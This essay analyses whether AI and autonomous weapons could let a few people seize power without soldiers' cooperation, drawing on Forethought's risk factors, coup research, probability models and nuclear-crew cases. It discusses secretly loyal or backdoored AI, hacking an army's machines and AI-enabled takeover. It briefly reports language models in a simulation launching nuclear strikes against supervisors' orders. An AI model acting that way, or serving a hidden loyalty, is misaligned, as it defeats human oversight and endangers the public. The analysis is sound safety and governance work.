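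Torges overstates how safe today's armies are when he says that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe. The generals who opposed Chun Doo-hwan's coup in South Korea in 1979 and those who opposed the Beijing crackdown in 1989 failed because other soldiers obeyed orders.

He also assumes an integrated force, while real armies run equipment of many ages and makers on separate networks. But American policy aims for integration. Help Net Security describes a Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that would use AI to combine information from across the armed forces and speed up commanders' decisions. One part of the strategy brings in nuclear command systems. Connecting information does not give one person control of every weapon, but it makes that control easier to establish later.

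Current AI is not perfectly obedient either. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which twelve language models played national decision-makers, and some disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. This kind of disobedience does not replace a soldier's refusal, because a soldier is more likely to refuse an order because it is illegal, and nothing suggests that these models disobeyed for that reason. A commander would rightly try to train such behaviour out of a weapon.

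Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses the misuse of AI to seize power as one of five risks. He worried that fully autonomous weapons could let one person or a handful run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. In March, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), he described one leader controlling 10 million drones and contrasted such a leader with today's commanders, whose soldiers can question or refuse unlawful orders.

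If each operator controlled 200 drones, the highest ratio anyone has demonstrated, ten million drones would need 50,000 operators. One leader could command the drones only if software replaced nearly all those operators too, as in Torges's limiting case. Amodei was not a neutral observer, since the US government had penalised his company over its limits on military use days before Business Today published his remarks. But he had made the argument in January, before the penalty.

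### Who the few people are in Forethought's three risk factors

Forethought's 2025 report identifies three ways that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to outperform leading human experts in planning, weapons design and hacking. They differ in who would gain power and in what those people would need from everyone else.

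Singular loyalty is an AI system's disposition to obey one leader above the law and other authorities. The few people in a position to secure it already hold high office, most obviously a head of state. He could argue openly for machines that obey him, on the grounds that he is the lawful commander-in-chief and a crisis leaves no time for debate. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so in some circumstances they obey his illegal orders. Engineers need not conspire for this to happen, but officials and legislators must accept a vague specification, and they may not see why the vagueness matters until the two authorities conflict.

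An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army but works for someone else. Forethought thinks that would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state. At present an executive would have trouble hiding the creation of such a system, because training a model takes many skilled people and some of them would probably notice. If AI systems took over the research, those people would no longer be involved. One generation of secretly loyal systems could then build the next, until some of them reached the armed forces.

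There is little direct evidence for secret loyalties in AI models. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 Forethought called this deception basic and easy to discover. It also distinguished a hidden trigger, which makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, from a loyalty that could guide a model in situations its makers did not foresee. But a test that finds no secret loyalty offers little reassurance because, as Help Net Security notes, inspectors cannot tell by looking at a model's weights and code which orders it will follow.

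Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. They might be company executives, senior officials or officers with the right security clearances. Unlike plotters relying on the other two risk factors, they don't need the army to have automated its weapons. Forethought imagines a military that still relies on human officers but gives most of them the same AI adviser. A few plotters with superior hacking tools take control of the adviser and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete, much as plotters in Singh's account use a radio station.

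Such access would be more exclusive if fewer organisations could build the best AI. Forethought expects the number to fall as costs rise, or if a government merges the projects. It also gives evidence against this. A dataset of the costliest models includes only four groups between 2000 and 2020 but more than twenty after that, and the cost of matching an existing model has been falling. Several similarly capable companies could expose or resist one another's misuse, unless their leaders worked together.

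The risk factors also strengthen one another. An executive with an openly loyal AI workforce could order it to build secretly loyal systems. A president with exclusive access to a powerful AI adviser could ask it whether the army's machines would obey him in a coup. Plotters now have to guess how soldiers will react, and the danger of guessing wrong deters many of them. A reliable answer would remove much of that deterrent, even if the number of people involved stayed the same.

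### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, an AI supplier, got into a dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) after refusing to let its model, Claude, be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The dispute had nothing to do with a coup, but someone seizing power in a highly automated state would want both uses.

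*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, summarizes a court opinion on the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept them. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 27 February Hegseth publicly directed the department to label the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

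The department argues that a supplier that reserves the right to forbid lawful uses could leave troops without a tool in the middle of an operation, and people might die. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for this fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would breach its terms. There is also a democratic argument that an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to one that supplies essential technology while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

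Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views and had denied it a fair process. Seventeen former national security officials supported it in a brief, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination, which suggested to them that the reasons came afterwards. Some critics thought that "any lawful use" protected too little. Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* cites the Oxford scholar Brianna Rosen's point that neither American nor international law clearly bans mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in all circumstances.

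The courts have split, partly because the department used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, threw out one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She doubted that the government really feared sabotage, since it had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and was discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security, covers a risk even if the supplier means no harm. The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent.

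On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the second designation still stood.

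When Anthropic refused new terms, the department lost a supplier but not its access to AI. It signed a contract with OpenAI for substitute systems. Meanwhile, according to Shany, the military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran, including to select targets. The refusal did not affect the copies the military already had, so the department could keep using them while it arranged for a replacement.

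During the case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied on weaker facts, that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If that is right, a model developer's power lies mostly in the next version. The developer could do little about a coup that lasted one night, but it would have more influence over the following months, when the new rulers would need repairs and improvements.

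A stronger veto would also create risks. A company able to switch off an army's software during a coup could also do it during a lawful war, or threaten to do it for money, and that power would belong to a few unelected executives. The June 2026 memorandum on military AI is meant to rule this out by contract.

Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The punishment did not ruin Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and that a Pentagon official repeated on television the next day that it was a supply-chain risk. A drone maker whose main customer is the Pentagon could lose most of its income by refusing, and its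 software would be more directly tied to the weapons than Claude is.

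## How small could the number get, and what would still take many people?

Five operators who could each refuse an illegal order might protect a state as well as 500 soldiers, or much less well. It depends on how likely each person is to refuse, how many refusals would stop the plan, and whether the plotters can work around the people who refuse. Simple probability models help compare these cases, but their numbers are only illustrations because nobody has measured how often soldiers refuse to take part in a seizure of power.

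### If the plan needs everyone

Suppose a plan needs every one of *n* people, and each refuses with probability *q*, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them comply is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each person a plan needs has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, five people all comply about 90 per cent of the time and 50 people about 36 per cent. With 500 people, the chance is about one in 24,000. A plan that needed all 500 would almost certainly fail even if soldiers nearly always obeyed, so a distributed veto doesn't require unusual courage from anyone.

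To stop a plan as often as 50 people who each have a 2 per cent chance of refusing, five people would each need a chance of about 18 per cent. To match 500 such people, they would each need a chance of about 87 per cent.

Few real plans need everyone to comply, though. When the president of Orvania ordered a battalion to close the parliament, 503 other people had some part in it, but the plan could have survived the refusal of almost any one soldier. It needed the minister, the chief of staff, the brigade commander and the battalion commander, unless the president replaced them. If each had a 2 per cent chance of refusing, all four would comply 92 per cent of the time. In the automated army, the minister, the chief of staff and the operator would all comply 94 per cent of the time. By this measure, replacing a battalion with machines makes almost no difference. But the soldiers were a check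 because they could refuse in large numbers, and measuring the effect of mass refusal needs a different model.

### If the plan can survive some refusals

Suppose each commander controls an equal share of the force, the troops do whatever their commander decides, and the plan fails only if at least a quarter of the force refuses.

| Commanders | Refusals needed to stop the plan | Chance of failure if each refuses with probability 20% | Chance of failure if each refuses with probability 30% |
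|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 59% | 76% |
| 20 | 5 | 37% | 76% |
| 100 | 25 | 13% | 89% |

Needing fewer people therefore does not always weaken the check that refusal provides. When each commander has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, four commanders are more than four times as likely to stop the plan as 100 are. At 30 per cent, the 100 are more likely to stop it.

In a large group, the share of people who refuse stays close to each person's chance of refusing. If each of 100 commanders has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, about 20 will refuse, and 25 would be unusual. With four commanders, one refusal makes up the quarter needed to stop the plan, and single refusals are common. As the group grows, luck matters less, and the outcome depends on whether the average commander's chance of refusing is above or below a quarter. With 1,000 commanders, the plan would fail less than once in 10,000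 times at 20 per cent and almost always at 30 per cent. The French mathematician Condorcet found the same pattern in juries in the eighteenth century. Adding jurors makes a majority verdict more reliable if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong.

Small groups therefore help whichever side would lose in a large one. In a country where most officers would go along with a coup, having only a few commanders helps the government, because those few might happen to refuse. In an established democracy, most officers would refuse, according to the many-hands argument, so having only a few commanders helps the plotter, because those few might happen to agree.

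Suppose nine out of ten commanders in Orvania would refuse, and a plotter needs 30 per cent of the army to act while the rest stand aside. If 100 company commanders each decide for themselves and he needs 30, his chance of finding that many willing is less than one in ten million. If he needs six of 20 battalion commanders, it is about 1 per cent. If five operators control the whole force and he needs two, it is about 8 per cent.

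Results for small groups also depend heavily on how a force is organised. If four commanders each control a quarter of the force, one refusal is enough to stop the plan, but if five each control a fifth, two have to refuse. When each commander has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, adding the fifth cuts the plan's chance of failure from 59 per cent to 26 per cent.

### Choosing, hiding and replacing

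These models assume that plotters pick people at random. In practice, plotters prefer people they expect to agree, and they can be choosier when they need fewer. Suppose Orvania has 30 trained operators, each with a four in five chance of refusing, and a plotter needs five on duty on the same night. If the plotter picked five at random, all five would comply about once in 3,000 tries. But there is a 74 per cent chance that at least five of the 30 are willing, and a plotter who knew which ones could put them on the same shift. If the army's 10,000 soldiers refused at the same rate, about 2,000 would be willing, but gathering a battalion of them would take hundreds of transfers, and other officers would notice.

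The plotter also has to find out who is willing. If one operator in five is willing, he has to sound out about 25 people to find five. If each approach carries a 5 per cent risk that somebody reports him, he has only a 28 per cent chance of approaching all 25 without being reported. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) quotes De Bruin's observation that the need for secrecy makes it hard for plotters to estimate their support in the army. A leak only helps if someone acts on it, as President Limann's failure to prepare in Ghana showed.

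Large plots leak more often because each person who knows might talk, just as each might refuse to take part. Automation could remove much of this risk by making plots smaller. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that governments know little about the systems AI companies use internally, which would also help plotters work in secret.

Plotters can also replace people who refuse. Suppose they have time to try three candidates for each post, and each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. All three would refuse 0.8 per cent of the time, leaving the post empty. The plotters would fill all of five posts 96 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had only one candidate for each. They would fill all of 50 posts 67 per cent of the time, and all of 500 only 2 per cent. Replacement therefore helps them most when there are few posts and a new operator can take over in minutes.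 But in filling five posts this way, they would on average approach slightly more than one person who refuses and then knows about the plot.

### People who refuse or obey together

Soldiers do not decide independently either. They share commanders, training and information. If they all believe an order is lawful, none of them has a reason to refuse. In Gabon, for example, Lieutenant Essone told his men they were going on manoeuvres.

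Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone believes the order is lawful, and so nobody refuses. Otherwise, each person independently refuses with a probability of 3 per cent. Each person's overall chance of refusing is still about 2 per cent, as in the first model, but the results for large groups are very different.

| People the plan needs | All comply, deciding independently | All comply, with a shared belief |
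|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 45% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 30% |

Five people are about as weak a check as before, but 500 are no longer an almost perfect one. Automation removes less protection than the first model suggests, because the soldiers provided less to begin with.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that adding voters achieves little when their votes are correlated, which can happen because they deliberate, share sources of information or vote strategically. Soldiers' decisions can be correlated for the same reasons, since they talk in barracks, hear the same broadcast and wait to see which side will win.

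A common way to model such dependence is to add an opinion leader who sways individual votes. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this approach into standard measures of correlation. A simple version for an army has each soldier copy a respected commander with probability *h* and otherwise decide alone. If the commander is as likely to refuse as anyone else, the correlation *ρ* between any two soldiers' decisions is *h*². A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent people to whom *n* soldiers are equivalent:

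n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If soldiers copy the commander half the time, *ρ* is 0.25, and 500 soldiers are equivalent to about four independent people, as are 5,000. Five operators who decided independently in separate places would be equivalent to five. If they sat in one control room and copied a commander half the time, they would be equivalent to two and a half. The formula describes how much a group's average decision varies, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of an extreme result, such as everyone complying.

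Correlation among soldiers' choices can also help stop a seizure. In Seoul, troops who had not yet reached the bridge held back because Colonel Cho told them to, and he did not have to persuade each of them. If soldiers follow their commander, the number of commanders and the differences among them matter more than the number of soldiers.

### One model in many machines

Machines that run the same software are an extreme case. If 300 robots run copies of one AI model and receive the same order with the same information, they will nearly always respond the same way, so the correlation is close to one and the robots are equivalent to one decider. Kleinberg and Raghavan made this argument in 2021 for algorithms that classify people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their argument that when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit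 of having many decision-makers disappears.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the effect in teams of up to 30 copies of a language model. The copies answered the same exam questions, then saw one another's answers and revised their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies produced no more variety than one. The copies already agreed almost completely (a correlation of about 0.97) before they saw one another's answers.

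Bertalanič and Fortuna found that on open-ended maths problems, 30 copies of a model were equivalent to about six independent ones if they did not see each other's answers, and to about two if they did. In the configurations they tested, only mixing different models got past this limit. They mostly used small models, and their test questions had correct answers, whereas an illegal order may come with a plausible justification. So the result is better evidence that copies reason similarly than that they would all obey such an order.

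An army could buy machines from several companies, but different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

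Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of job applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20 per cent. By analogy, if an illegal order is worded so that one supplier's machines accept it, other suppliers' machines may well accept it too.

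*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement among models depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on which models and questions the researchers include. Models may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading. Similarly, two officers may both refuse to shell a parliament because the order is plainly illegal, without either having influenced the other. A high correlation among refusals is not a sign of weakness if it comes from a clear law.

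Copies of a model can also behave differently in different places. A robot at the parliament door sees different things from one outside a power station, and its commander may have given it different instructions. But the copies share any weaknesses in their software. Forethought warns that if one AI project designed most of an army's autonomous weapons in a hurry, the designs might reuse so many techniques that a few flaws would be enough to compromise most of them. A plotter could then disable some machines and take control of others at the same time. On the other hand, if the shared model refuses an illegal order, every copy refuses it.

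### Would rival forces stop them?

A plotter with an obedient fleet still needs everyone else with weapons to stand aside. Many rulers guard against coups by dividing their forces so that one part can fight another. According to Choulis and colleagues, when General Tanai's tank brigade tried to take power in Afghanistan in 1990, armoured units of the paramilitary police fought it heavily in the capital. But Choulis and colleagues also cite research finding that divided armies fight less well. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their forces despite a significant risk that the army will retaliate.

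The plotter may not need a fully automated army, just as earlier plotters did not need the whole of a human one. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report with two colleagues, told Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that 10 per cent of an army's AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He accepted that a plotter with a third of the army would lose to the other two thirds if those two thirds all knew they were on the same side.

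This is Singh's account of coups, with machines in place of officers. An officer who stands aside may change his mind when he sees others resist, while a machine will stay inactive if its designers programmed it to do so when its orders conflict. That rule is sensible in a confusing battle because it prevents mistaken attacks, but in a coup it would help whoever moved first. Whether rival machines are a check therefore depends on what they do when the chain of command breaks down, as well as on who owns them.

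Partial automation could also help a ruler who is already in power. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (Roff, 2016) argued that debates about these weapons should consider their use at home as much as in war. A reader replied that even modest automation could reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs to survive. That is easier to believe than a fully automated coup, because the ruler would keep soldiers for the jobs that machines do badly. Since he would need fewer soldiers, he could choose the most loyal.

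### Have machines made coups easier before?

Armies have replaced soldiers with machines before, when they adopted tanks and other armoured vehicles. Choulis and colleagues tested whether this made coups more common. They measured the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers in countries around the world from 1979 to 2019. Their data covered 6,153 country-years, 155 of which had at least one coup attempt.

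Armies that were more mechanised attempted fewer coups. The estimated chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5 per cent for armies at the bottom of the mechanisation scale, 1.8 per cent for an army more mechanised than three quarters of the sample, and about 0.6 per cent at the top of the scale. The pattern held after accounting for military spending, national income, the type of government and recent conflicts.

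The proposed explanation is that heavy weapons make a failed coup more destructive. If officers misjudge their colleagues' loyalties, two armoured units may fight in the capital, so plotters unsure of support prefer not to start. Tanks are also slow to arrive, easy to see and hard to move through a city. In Turkey in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of bases and kept many tanks from getting out.

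This is good evidence that giving soldiers more firepower does not automatically bring more coups, but it is a limited guide to autonomous weapons. A ruler who fears his army may avoid buying it tanks, which would produce the same pattern even if tanks had no effect. The study also used Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which leaves out self-coups. Drones can fly over a blocked gate, and a plotter may worry less about a fight in which his side loses only machines. The risk of destroying the capital and uncertainty about how rival machines would behave would still deter some people.

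Research on army size is closer to the many-hands argument. Choulis and colleagues cite studies finding that larger armies attempt fewer coups, and one explanation is that plotters are harder to recruit and coordinate in a large force. A mechanising army can gain power while losing soldiers, so the two findings point in opposite directions for an army that automates. Neither study can show which effect would be larger if most of the soldiers were gone.

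### Fewer people who could start a coup

Central control reduces the number of people who could start a seizure of power, as well as the number who could refuse to take part in one. If armoured cars at Burma Camp had needed authorisation from headquarters, eight dismissed soldiers could not have driven them away.

Suppose 1,000 officers and sergeants in Orvania could each lead armed troops out of barracks. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to seize power in any year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The country would have a successful coup about once a century. Now suppose only five people can move the force, and every attempt succeeds. For the risk to stay the same, each of the five would need a one in 500 chance of trying in any year, 20 times as high as before.

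If plotters act when their chance of success is high enough, as in Capozza's model, people who would never have attempted a seizure with a one in ten chance would be tempted if success were certain. People who reach the top of an army or a government may also be more ambitious than the average sergeant. But central control could make a country with frequent mutinies safer overall.

Central control is much less useful to an established democracy, where junior officers hardly ever attempt coups. Davidson told Filan that such countries look robust against military coups but less so against self-coups, and he gave Venezuela and Hungary as examples of leaders removing the limits on their power step by step. Central control would strengthen the people who attempt self-coups.

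### Crowds and strikes

Crowds can stop a seizure by making soldiers choose between firing and giving up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a restraint besides soldiers refusing orders. A government that does too much harm to the population from which it recruits soldiers and police risks being overthrown or left undefended. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government predict unrest and stop it before it grew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a dictator suppresses uprisings with a completely loyal army and police force of drones and robots.

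Heavy weapons have often worked badly against a hostile population. Choulis and colleagues cite Lyall and Wilson's finding that mechanised armies are less likely to defeat insurgents, and other research that links mechanisation to longer civil wars. Drones might do better because they can watch people as well as attack them, or worse because they cannot win people's trust or learn from them what their neighbours are planning. Machines may therefore be better at dispersing crowds than at governing people afterwards.

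Strikes depend on the state needing the strikers. Suppose a new government collapses if a quarter of essential work stops, and machines already do a share *a* of that work. The share of the remaining workers who have to strike is then

0.25 / (1 − a)

Suppose a government falls if a quarter of the work it depends on stops. With no automation, a quarter of the workers would have to strike to bring it down. If machines do half the work, half of the remaining workers would have to strike, and if machines do three quarters, all of them would. Beyond that, no strike could stop enough work to bring the government down.

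The formula treats all work as equally important, which makes the government look harder to stop than it is. In 1920 the loss of electricity alone disrupted much of Berlin, and relatively few people run a power grid. The people who maintain the machines could also strike. But clerks would find it harder to stop an automated state, and if workers believe that a strike cannot succeed, many will stay at work even if together they could stop the government.

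### The staff needed to govern

Orvania's colonel needed 300 people to act, 4,500 to stand aside and 40,000 to keep the country running. Automated weapons mainly reduce the first two numbers. The third would stay large until machines could do the jobs of tax officials, nurses, engineers and police. Even if machines did 90 per cent of that work, it would still take 4,000 people.

Davidson told Filan that a military government in Ghana handed back power because of widespread discontent. He thought that sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who would not cooperate. Forethought reports an estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If robots could do the jobs of Orvania's 40,000 workers, who each work 1,800 hours a year, they would cost about $1.3 billion a year at $18 an hour and less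 than $72 million at under $1 an hour. Forethought adds that robots would need significant technical progress before they could match people at all tasks, so price is not yet the main obstacle.

Governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought expects a similar effect if governments can get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies. A ruler would then lose less revenue when people stopped working, but he would depend more on the few companies paying those taxes, whose owners could bargain with him in ways that clerks cannot.

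Forethought also warns that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, leaving nobody who could restrain him. But his allies may expect this. In Myerson's example, each captain would fight only for an income of 2.5. If captains expected their leader to replace them with machines after four years on average, and to pay them nothing afterwards, each would need 5. Thirty captains would then cost 150, more than the island's whole revenue of 90. The prospect of automation could therefore make a coup harder to organise while its leader still needs people. A president who already commands an automated force needs fewer captains, so he has to promise less.

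### Foreign governments

Foreign opposition to a seizure of power, such as France's to the coups in Gabon and Dahomey, does not depend on how many people the seizure needed. Choulis and colleagues note that scholars attribute part of the decline in coups to stronger international opposition. If an automated army relied on other countries for chips, parts and software, those countries might even be able to hurt it more easily than an army of conscripts.

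Foreign intervention is a much weaker check on a large power. No country could have sent paratroopers into Moscow in 1991. Forethought accepts that outsiders could prevent a permanent takeover of a single state. But it fears that a country far ahead of all others in AI could eventually dominate them, so that whoever seized power there would face no effective outside opposition. That would require a much larger lead in AI than any country is known to have.

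### What depends on better AI

| Claim | Technology it needs |
|---|---|
| Part of the army can seize power while the rest stands aside | None that is new if soldiers do the work. Replacing them would take machines that can hold buildings and detain people |
| Machines can drive crowds off the streets | Existing armed drones, if the ruler is willing to kill |
| Plotters can take over much of an army by hacking | Stronger hacking tools, and more autonomous weapons than armies have now |
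| Machines can replace striking office workers | Existing AI for some tasks, and further progress for most of the rest |
| Machines can replace striking nurses, engineers and police | Robots far more capable than those of 2026 |
| A few people can secretly build an army of their own | AI that can design and manufacture weapons with hardly any human help |

Secretly building an army would reduce the number of people needed the most, because the plotters would not need any existing force to obey them. Forethought points out that, at present, any private army large enough to matter would take many people a long time to build, and somebody would notice. In its scenario, AI systems do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots run the factories. Until both are possible, the people building and supplying such an army could refuse to help or reveal the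 plan, just as soldiers can.

Seizing power by hacking an army's weapons is probably closer to feasible than it was when Forethought published its report in April 2025. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. But taking over an army's weapons during a crisis would be harder than breaking into ordinary software, and the weapons now in service could not hold a capital without soldiers.

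Replacing striking workers also takes time, even when suitable machines exist, and Kapp's government lasted only four days. A colonel who needed a year to automate the ministries would have to persuade most of the 40,000 to keep working until then. A president planning a self-coup could automate the ministries first, while he was still governing lawfully and officials had no reason to strike.

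## Can the norms of a few people do the work of many refusals?

Nuclear forces are the closest precedent for an automated army. A missile crew in an underground control centre can launch weapons that would kill millions of people, and no battalion has to agree. American crews have the same duty as other soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Governments have spent decades choosing and training such people, so if the norms of a few people can replace the refusals of many, nuclear forces are the most likely place to find evidence of it.

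### Doubters in the missile force

In 1973, while training to launch American Minuteman missiles, Major Harold Hering asked how a crew could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The air force took him out of the class. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), by a writer who dedicated a book to Hering, reports that the air force considered the answer beyond his "need to know". Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He appealed for two years, lost his career and an expected promotion, and became a long-distance truck driver.

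Hering had not refused anything. He told the board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out lawful orders, and he wanted to be able to recognise one. Decades later he said he had thought his actions were proper but had still felt ashamed.

The air force had already removed another trainee, Lieutenant John VanderMolen, in 1970. The federal appeals court ruling on his case, *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (D.C. Circuit, 1977), describes how an instructor invited students with qualms about nuclear weapons to speak up. VanderMolen had just learned that American strategy might involve destroying large population centres, and that launch officers would not know their targets. He explained his moral objections. The air force withheld his promotion to captain and then discharged him, on the ground that he had "expressed a doubt as to his ability to execute a missile launch order". Six years after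 he was discharged, the court voided the decision because the board that first heard him had given him no lawyer and kept no transcript.

The air force screens nuclear launch crews for reliability because deterrence works only if an enemy believes that crews will fire when ordered. Crews known to debate their orders might invite an attack. But the screening can also remove people who ask about the law. Suppose 10 of every 100 trainees would refuse an unlawful launch order, and the air force removes eight of them for something they say in training. Only two of the remaining 92 would then refuse.

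Trainees without a general objection to nuclear weapons may rely on what their instructors tell them about policy. In 1981 one trainee learned at a briefing that an unprovoked first strike would violate American policy. He then said that he could "turn the key" on a valid order, according to the U.S. Claims Court (1989). His answer is reasonable, but a crew that does not know its targets can hardly tell whether an order follows the policy.

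### What Arkhipov and Petrov did

Vasily Arkhipov is famous for refusing to let a Soviet submarine fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis, though the surviving accounts describe something less formal. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the submarine, B-59, whose batteries were nearly flat. Arkhipov was on board as chief of staff of its brigade.

The National Security Archive (2022) gives the account of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. After B-59 surfaced, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and mistook the low-flying aircraft, gunfire and searchlights for an attack. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never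 reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, told it differently. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Savitsky ordered his men to ready the torpedo while the boat was still submerged, after hours of heat and bad air that had made duty officers faint. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Peace News adds that Savitsky needed both men's consent to fire, which would have given Arkhipov a veto, but Arkhipov doesn't use it in either account. He left out his own part in the incident in his one public talk about it, in 1997. In both accounts, a senior colleague's advice mattered a great deal, but Arkhipov was helping a frightened captain correct a mistake, which is easier than defying a superior who has thought about what he wants.

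Stanislav Petrov did not refuse an order either. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel was on duty at the command centre for early-warning satellites when a computer reported several missile launches from the United States. The visual images did not confirm the launches. Petrov reasoned that the Americans would not make a surprise attack with only a few missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable, so he reported the alarm as false.

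Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov said. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, higher command centres would have assessed it, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. Petrov's superiors praised him at first. According to RFE/RL, they then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him, and he retired early. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed any of them would have reported an attack.

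A less famous incident is better evidence that nuclear officers think for themselves. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one division's centre obeyed and that all the others recognised the order as a mistake. But they were judging whether the order was genuine, so the incident doesn't show that officers would refuse an unlawful order that really came from a president.

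The cases of Hering, Arkhipov and Petrov show that one well-placed person's judgement can matter, and that an institution may punish him for using it. They don't show how often people in such posts would refuse an unlawful order, because none of the three received one. People also remember these stories because they ended well, and nobody has a list of the officers who had doubts and kept quiet.

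### What soldiers say they would do

Surveys cover more people, though they record only what people say. In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American service members. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty*, written by the researchers, adds that 9 per cent would "obey any order" and 9 per cent did not know.

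If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 80 per cent would be only about three points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether people who recognise the duty would act on it. The lab's director, Charli Carpenter, calls that "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Opinions on related subjects can also change fast. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that, during the American bombing campaign that month, support for the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons fell by ten points among military-trained Americans.

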